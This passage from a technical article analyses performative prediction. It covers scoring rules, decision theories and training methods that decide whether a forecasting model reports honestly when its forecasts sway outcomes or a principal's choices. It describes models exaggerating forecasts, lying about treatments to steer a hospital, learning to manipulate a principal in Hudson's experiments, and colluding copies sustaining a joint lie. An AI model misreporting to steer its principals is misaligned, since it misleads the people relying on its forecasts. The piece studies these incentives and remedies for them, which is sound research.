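Decision theory offers another way to describe what a forecaster takes as given. Under causal decision theory, an agent chooses the act with the best expected consequences, holding fixed whatever the act does not cause. Under evidential decision theory, the agent treats each possible act as evidence and chooses the one with the highest expected value, given that the agent performs it.

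The theories disagree if the newspaper prints the answer of an identical copy and keeps the model's own answer sealed until someone scores it. With the response function from the worked example, suppose the model is about to announce 0.80. It expects its copy to do the same, which gives the event a probability of 0.725. A causal forecaster treats that probability as outside its control, so 0.725 now looks like a better report than 0.80. But changing its own report also changes what it expects of its copy, and only at 0.70 does it have no reason to change its mind. That makes 0.70 the only ratifiable report. (The term comes from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey.)

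An evidential forecaster reasons that its copy will announce the same forecast, so it chooses the performatively optimal 0.80. Treutlein and Hudson connect these results to philosopher Hilary Greaves's 2013 work on causal and evidential theories of what to believe. They say that her deliberational causal theory leads to fixed points, while the evidential theory leads to the optimum.

Causal reasoning doesn't always make a forecaster honest. If the newspaper prints the model's own answer, the readers' reaction is an ordinary causal effect, and a causal forecaster that understands this will also announce 0.80. It would report a fixed point only if it wrongly treated the outcome as outside its control.

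Training methods differ in the same way. The table shows where each would take the forecast in the worked example.

| Training method | Newspaper prints the model's answer | Newspaper prints only a copy's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent with outcomes held fixed | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| REINFORCE on each forecast's own score | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Selection among whole models, each with its own readers | 0.80 | 0.80 |

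REINFORCE leads to the same forecasts as a causal score-maximiser, and selection among whole models leads to the same forecasts as an evidential one. Ordinary gradient descent matches neither, because it leaves out even the forecast's causal influence on the outcome.

The match is in the forecasts that training produces, and it doesn't show how the model reasons in new situations. Old records contain neither case in the table, so a model trained only on those records gets no feedback favouring one theory over the other. If the model reasons about its choice at all, it may have learned its decision theory from the text it was trained to predict.

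## Using rules designed for score-maximisers as training losses

Theorists have designed several scoring rules that keep the expert honest, or nearly honest, even when its forecasts influence the outcome. A developer can use any of these rules as a training loss. But the theorems behind them are about which report an expert prefers, whereas a loss affects a network only through the updates it produces. Changing the rule may therefore greatly change the expert's report without changing the trained model's forecast.

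### Exponential rules for two outcomes

In the worked example, the quadratic rule leads the expert to report 0.80 when the true probability is 0.725. For two outcomes, the expert's error is at most |f′(p)| · |g(p)| / g′(p), where g is the slope of the honest score. A rule can therefore shrink the error if g is small compared with its own rate of change. If g(p) = e^(Kp), the ratio is 1/K everywhere, and a larger K means a smaller error. Oesterheld and colleagues use such exponential rules to prove that, for two outcomes and any limit L on the slope of f, some proper rule keeps the expert's error below any chosen size. (Chan had studied two-outcome forecasts with influence in 2022, but only for particular forms of f.)

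Up to a constant factor, the rule gives a score of e^(Kp)(1/K + 1 − p) if the event happens and e^(Kp)(1/K − p) if it doesn't. With K = 25, the expert in the worked example reports 0.713 and the event happens 70.3% of the time, so the error falls from 7.5 percentage points to 1.

The expert still has a preference between fixed points. The honest score under this rule rises with p, so in the bank-run example with K = 50 the expert announces a 93% chance of a run, and a run follows 92% of the time. The mirror image of the rule, which gives its highest scores to confident forecasts of safety, would lead the expert to announce 9%. A principal could use this preference to pick the better outcome, but only if it already knew roughly where the fixed points were.

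The rules that keep the error small also make the stakes vary enormously. Under an exponential rule, the penalty for a small misreport is proportional to e^(Kp), so it is e^(K/6) times as large near 2/3 as near 1/2. Oesterheld and colleagues write this factor as e^(L/(6√2ε)), where ε is the permitted error in L2 distance. For ε = 0.01, it is about 360 when L = 0.5 and about 130,000 when L = 1. The true factor is higher, because the K in their proof only guarantees an error below 2ε. Guaranteeing an error below ε takes twice the K, which squares the factor, giving about 130,000 for L = 0.5 and 17 billion for L = 1.

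They also prove that every rule with such a guarantee has stakes that grow exponentially as the permitted error shrinks. This second theorem is weak at ordinary precision. For L = 1 and an error of 0.01, it implies only that the penalty for a two-point misreport varies by a factor of at least 7 between probabilities of 1/4 and 3/4, so a much gentler rule than the exponential one might exist. For an error of 0.001, the factor is at least 5 × 10²⁰.

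### The exponential rule as a loss

With the outcome held fixed, the average training step under the exponential rule is

K e^(Kp) (f(p) − p)

In the worked example this is zero only at 0.70, and the quadratic rule also takes the model there. The exponential rule corrects an exaggeration that ordinary gradient descent does not produce, and using it still leaves the developer with uneven stakes.

With K = 50, the expert stays within one percentage point if the slope of f is at most 0.5. At this K, steps near 2/3 are about 4,200 times as large as steps near 1/2 for the same error. If the learning rate removes a tenth of the error per step near 2/3, halving an error takes 7 steps there and about 29,000 near 1/2. The same learning rate would overshoot by a lot at 0.9, so a developer would have to lower it further, and learning near 1/2 would almost stop.

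Questions also share the same weights in a network, so fitting one better can mean fitting another worse. Suppose the network can't fit two questions at once, with true probabilities of 1/2 and 2/3, and has to divide ten percentage points of error between them. The quadratic rule splits the error evenly. With K = 50, the exponential rule puts more than nine of the ten points on the question near 1/2. Oesterheld and colleagues expected this kind of imbalance, and compare it to paying a human expert millions of dollars near 2/3 and a few cents near 1/2.

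The exponential rule helps more with a model trained by REINFORCE, which rewards forecasts for influencing the event, something the expert also considers. If the sampled forecasts are very close together, training in the worked example with K = 25 ends near 0.713 instead of 0.80. But the model has to vary its forecasts to learn, and the exponential rule penalises an overshoot far more than an equal undershoot. If the samples have a standard deviation of five percentage points, their mean settles at 0.651, and the event then happens 69% of the time. The model therefore understates the probability, by more than the expert can overstate it under the exponential rule.

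### Why three outcomes are harder

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that no proper rule can make the expert's error arbitrarily small when there are three outcomes and the only thing known about f is a limit on its slope.

The proof is geometric. Forecasts of three outcomes fill a triangle, and the honest score G is a curved surface above it, with contour lines. If the expert reports p and the true distribution is q, its expected score is the height at q of the plane that touches the surface at p. That plane is level along the direction of the contour through p, so an expert whose report is wrong in that direction loses almost nothing.

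Suppose the world responds to a sideways shift in the report by moving the true distribution uphill. The expert gains height in proportion to its influence and incurs almost no penalty for the sideways error, so it misreports. With two outcomes, forecasts lie on a line, so there is no sideways direction. A steeper rule doesn't help with three outcomes, because the penalty for sideways errors depends on how sharply the contours bend, and a contour that encloses a disc of reasonable size must have nearly straight stretches.

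The theorem rules out a perfect rule, but a useful one may still exist. For L = 0.5, the construction shows that no rule can guarantee an error below roughly 0.006 in L2 distance. The quadratic rule guarantees an error of at most 0.41, so a better rule's guarantee could fall anywhere between the two.

The impossibility result doesn't carry over to ordinary gradient descent. If training holds the outcome constant, the quadratic rule's average step is zero exactly at the fixed points, for any number of outcomes. Training may still fail to converge.

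### Scoring the error itself

The expert exaggerates because its score includes the outcome's variance, which the expert can lower. Boeken and colleagues propose scoring only the error. The principal doesn't know the true probability, so it can't observe the error directly, but it can estimate the error without bias from at least two independent outcomes that follow the same forecast.

For two outcomes y₁ and y₂, their estimate of the squared error simplifies to

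(p − y₁)(p − y₂)

The average of each bracket is p − f(p), so the average of the product is (p − f(p))². An expert penalised by this amount does best at a fixed point and has no preference between fixed points, since they all have zero error. With more outcomes, the estimate is the squared gap between the forecast and the observed frequency, minus a correction for chance.

This rule has the same effect under both kinds of training. With the outcomes held fixed, its average gradient equals that of the quadratic loss. Under REINFORCE, it removes the reward for making the event easier to predict. The table shows where training ends in the worked example, assuming sampled forecasts lie close together.

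| Scoring rule | Gradient descent, outcomes held fixed | REINFORCE |
|---|---|---|
| Quadratic | 0.700 | 0.800 |
| Exponential, K = 25 | 0.700 | 0.713 |
| Product of two errors | 0.700 | 0.700 |

The second outcome is hard to get, because a bank fails or survives only once. The rule therefore suits simulated readers, or a forecast that many similar towns read and respond to independently. The rule is also noisy, so telling the honest forecast of 0.70 from the exaggerated one of 0.80 at two standard errors takes about 11,000 pairs of outcomes for each forecast.

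### Conditional forecasts

Most events don't repeat, and some response functions have no fixed point. Hudson describes an intensive care unit that gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death exceeds 70%. One type of patient dies 90% of the time without extra care and 20% of the time with it. No forecast can be right for these patients, and gradient descent would push the forecast back and forth across the threshold. A score-maximising expert would forecast exactly 70%, so these patients would get no extra care and 90% of them would die.

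The conditional forecasts, 90% without extra care and 20% with it, are correct whatever the hospital does. Boeken and colleagues prove a general version of this. If we know only which variables affect which, we can be sure that a correct forecast exists if and only if the outcome is independent of the forecast given the condition. In the hospital example, this means that the forecast affects the outcome only through the hospital's choice of care.

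Even when a correct forecast exists, the expert may not have a reason to report it. Othman and Sandholm showed that the expert may lie about actions not taken, and Boeken and colleagues prove that it may also lie about the action that is taken. Suppose one treatment works half the time and another works 90% of the time, but a cautious hospital uses the second only if the expert forecasts at least a 95% chance of success. An honest expert gets an average quadratic score of 0.75, because the hospital uses the first treatment. If the expert reports 95% for the second, the hospital uses it and the expected score is 0.9075. Boeken and colleagues show that none of the usual scoring rules can guarantee honesty for every way a principal might turn forecasts into actions.

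Gradient descent would not find this lie. If a model has learned the 90% figure from old records, then the hospital never uses the second treatment and no outcome pushes the forecast towards 95%. A method that samples varied forecasts could find the lie.

One remedy is to assume that the principal always takes the action with the highest expected utility according to the forecasts. Boeken and colleagues then reward the expert with the principal's utility plus a small proper score. The weight on the proper score must be less than the gap in expected utility between any two actions, so that the expert never gains by steering the principal to a worse action whose outcome is easier to forecast. In Othman and Sandholm's example, success is worth 1 and the gap is 0.25. With a weight of 0.2 on the quadratic score, an honest expert expects a reward of 0.65 and a lying expert expects 0.41.

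Damani and colleagues trained language models with a reward of the same form, but gave the two parts equal weight. It still ensures honesty, so the limit on the weight is sufficient but not always necessary. Their reward is one of the few rules for score-maximisers that developers have used to train language models by reinforcement learning.

Boeken and colleagues also consider a forecaster that fits its parameters to data without trying to maximise its score. If the principal takes every action with nonzero probability, the model can represent the truth, and there is enough data, then a single round of retraining with a strictly proper loss gives correct conditional forecasts, and the next round leaves them unchanged. This requires no special rule, but the principal must still sometimes take every action, which is as demanding as before.

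### Paying forecasters for beating each other

Hudson's solution, published at the AAAI conference in 2025, relaxes a different assumption by using several forecasters. Each reports on every action, and when the principal has taken one, forecaster i receives

Sᵢ = s(pᵢ, y) − Σⱼ≠ᵢ s(pⱼ, y) / (n − 1)

Here s is an ordinary symmetric, strictly proper rule, pᵢ is the forecaster's report for the action taken, and n is the number of forecasters. Each forecaster earns its own ordinary score minus the average of the others' ordinary scores. If the principal takes an action that is easier to predict, everyone's ordinary score rises and the differences stay the same. These differences add up to zero across the forecasters.

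The principal also needs a rule for choosing an action when the forecasters disagree. In Hudson's main theorem, the principal believes the most favourable forecast for each action and takes the action with the best of these forecasts. The table applies this rule to Othman and Sandholm's example, in which action 1 succeeds with probability 0.5 and action 2 with probability 0.25. Both forecasters are honest about action 2, and s is the log score.

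| A's report for action 1 | B's report for action 1 | Action taken | A's expected score | B's expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.20 | 0.50 | 1 | −0.223 | +0.223 |
| 0.20 | 0.20 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The last row isn't an equilibrium, because either forecaster could switch to 0.50, make the principal take action 1 and earn 0.223. Hudson's proof generalises this. In any equilibrium, every forecaster expects a score of zero. If all the forecasters understate the best action, one of them can profit by forecasting it honestly. If someone overstates a worse action and the principal takes it, a rival can profit by forecasting that action honestly. So in every equilibrium the principal takes its best action, and all the forecasts for that action are honest.

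Forecasts for other actions can still be wrong, within limits. If A's forecast for action 2 is bad enough, B can profit by overstating action 2 just enough to get it taken. When the true probability is 25%, this rules out forecasts below about 8% under the log score. Under the quadratic score, it can fail to rule out even a forecast of zero.

Hudson proves that any symmetric rule that achieves the same result, whatever preferences the principal has, must be a zero-sum rule of this kind. Hudson concludes that incentives for honesty are unlikely to arise by accident. That follows for score-maximisers, but ordinary gradient descent needs no such incentive because its updates leave out the reward for influence.

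The competition also reduces the need for dangerous experiments. In Chen and colleagues' scheme, the principal had to give every action some chance of being chosen. With zero-sum scoring and mild conditions on how the principal randomises, it only has to randomise among actions it would be willing to take, and the forecasts for all of those actions are honest in equilibrium. The gain is smaller for a trained model, because the excluded actions still produce no data.

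One of Hudson's decision rules may suit training better than it suits experts. If the principal takes an action on which the forecasters disagree whenever there is one, the expert has a strict incentive to be honest about every action. With experts, a little noise makes the rule unworkable, because the principal then picks actions for reasons unrelated to its preferences. During training, the same behaviour would collect outcomes where the forecasts are least settled.

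### Two copies of one model

The proof assumes that all the forecasters know the true probabilities, and Hudson lists loosening this assumption as future work. Suppose the rival knows nothing and forecasts 0.50 for both actions, and the principal averages the two forecasts for each action. The informed forecaster's penalty is then constant. It scores zero if it reports honestly, but 0.131 if it understates action 1 as 0.20, which makes the principal take action 2. A lone expert gains exactly as much from the same lie. Hudson has searched for a rule that keeps forecasters honest when they have private information, and now doubts that one exists.

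Running two copies of the same model gives both forecasters the same beliefs, but it gives them a reason to report honestly only if each copy treats the other's report as fixed, as a causal decision theorist would. A copy that expects the other to match its report will expect a score of zero whatever it reports, so it has no reason to prefer the honest report. Selecting among whole models by their scores against their own copies would also fail, because every model would score zero.

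A training program can simply impose the required assumption. It runs the model twice and treats the second copy's forecasts as constants when it computes the gradient. If dₐ is the probability that the principal takes action a, and sₐ and s′ₐ are the two copies' expected scores for that action, the gradient for the first copy is

Σ dₐ ∇sₐ + Σ (sₐ − s′ₐ) ∇dₐ

The second sum is the reward for steering the principal. When the copies make identical forecasts, every sₐ equals s′ₐ, so this sum is zero. The remaining gradient is the same as the one from training with a stop-gradient on the choice.

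If the principal makes a hard choice, ∇dₐ is zero almost everywhere and the second sum disappears even when the copies disagree. Treutlein pointed out that this makes gradient descent on Hudson's zero-sum objective the same as gradient descent on the stop-gradient objective, so it still needs exploration. He added that a non-local method, such as random search, could keep the benefit of the zero-sum rule.

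REINFORCE with widely spread samples is such a method. In the earlier example, a sampling standard deviation of 0.2 was enough for training on the quadratic score to produce the false forecast for action 1. If the program instead samples two forecasts, the principal believes the higher one, and each sample's reward is its own score minus the other's, the mean forecast settles within about 0.001 of the true 0.50.

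### Hudson's experiments

Hudson tested the zero-sum objective in the toy environment where gradient descent had taught a network to steer its principal. The environment had eight actions, eight possible outcomes and eight context variables. A second neural network with random weights took the context and an action as input and set the true probabilities of the outcomes. The principal had random preferences and believed the most favourable forecast for each action. Except where noted, Hudson again differentiated through the principal's choice.

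The first experiment compared three objectives, the first of which was the plain score. The second, the "exact" zero-sum version, trained the model against a constant copy of its own forecasts. The third used dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network, to get two slightly different forecasts from one model, and trained each against the other. Hudson applied dropout to all three so that it would not explain the differences between them.

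The plain score produced the manipulation described earlier. Under both zero-sum versions, accuracy across all eight actions and the principal's utility kept improving, and both were better than under the plain score by a statistically significant margin. The result held when Hudson replaced the log score with the Brier score, averaged the forecasts instead of believing the most favourable one, used more than two forecasters, pretrained the model on historical data, or let the principal choose only among actions of above-median expected utility.

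The second experiment started with models that had already learned to manipulate. Hudson compared the two zero-sum versions with removing the gradient through the principal's choice, which resembles training on historical data. The exact version performed like removing the gradient, as expected from the formula above. The dropout version reduced manipulation faster and further, and led to higher utility. Its advantage was statistically significant over removing the gradient, but not over the exact version.

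Hudson only guesses at why dropout helped. When the two forecasts differ, the second sum in the gradient is no longer zero, and the more accurate copy gains if the principal takes the action that copy forecasts better. This could lead the principal to return to an action that earlier manipulation had made it avoid. The preprint gave a different possible explanation, that the principal tried a wider range of actions during training. If the first explanation is right, the most successful method still rewards some influence over the principal's choice, namely steering it towards actions on which the copies disagree.

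The experiments are good evidence about gradients. They confirm that a network learns to manipulate when the program rewards manipulation, and that two ways of cancelling the reward have nearly the same effect. They can't establish how a model that pursues a high score would respond to zero-sum scoring, because these small networks didn't need to represent a score or search for reports that would raise it. Hudson also regards the theorems as the main result, since they concern models that behave more like agents than current ones do.

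Removing an incentive to influence the choice also doesn't create an incentive to avoid influencing it. In the last row of the table above, both forecasters lie and the principal takes the worse action, yet neither forecaster scores worse than it would by being honest. Forecasters that cared only about their scores would abandon this arrangement, but two copies of a model that preferred action 2 for some other reason could maintain it and still score as well as they would by being honest. Training with a stop-gradient also provides no incentive to avoid influencing the choice, because it penalises inaccuracy in the forecasts that are tested against an outcome, regardless of which action produced that outcome.

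### Adding decision problems to pretraining

The zero-sum objective can make a difference only where forecasts influence a decision during training. Most of a language model's training is predicting existing text, and Hudson doubts that any method confined to such data could instil incentives that carry over to forecasts that do influence decisions. Hudson suggests mixing small decision problems into pretraining. Human decisions would be too expensive to collect in bulk, but a simple AI system could act as the principal, and previous-generation models could write many of the problems.

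In the running example, this would supply evidence that the historical record lacks. The three rules that fit the record would lead a model to publish 0.60, 0.70 or 0.80. If simulated readers responded as the newspaper's do, ordinary gradient descent would correct the forecasts of 0.60 and 0.80 and leave 0.70 unchanged. The quadratic scoring rule is enough for this because the correction comes from the new data. A zero-sum score would matter only if the training method rewarded influence.

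Hudson mainly worries that the model might learn to avoid manipulation only in problems that look like the training ones, though Hudson thinks this would be a somewhat unnatural way to generalise. The same worry applies to removing manipulation after pretraining, which Hudson would attempt only in controlled settings and with a myopic model. The risk seems larger for a model that can recognise artificial problems. Even a model that generalised well would learn how simulated principals respond to forecasts, so to find the fixed point for a real newspaper, it would also have to know how the newspaper's readers differ from those principals.
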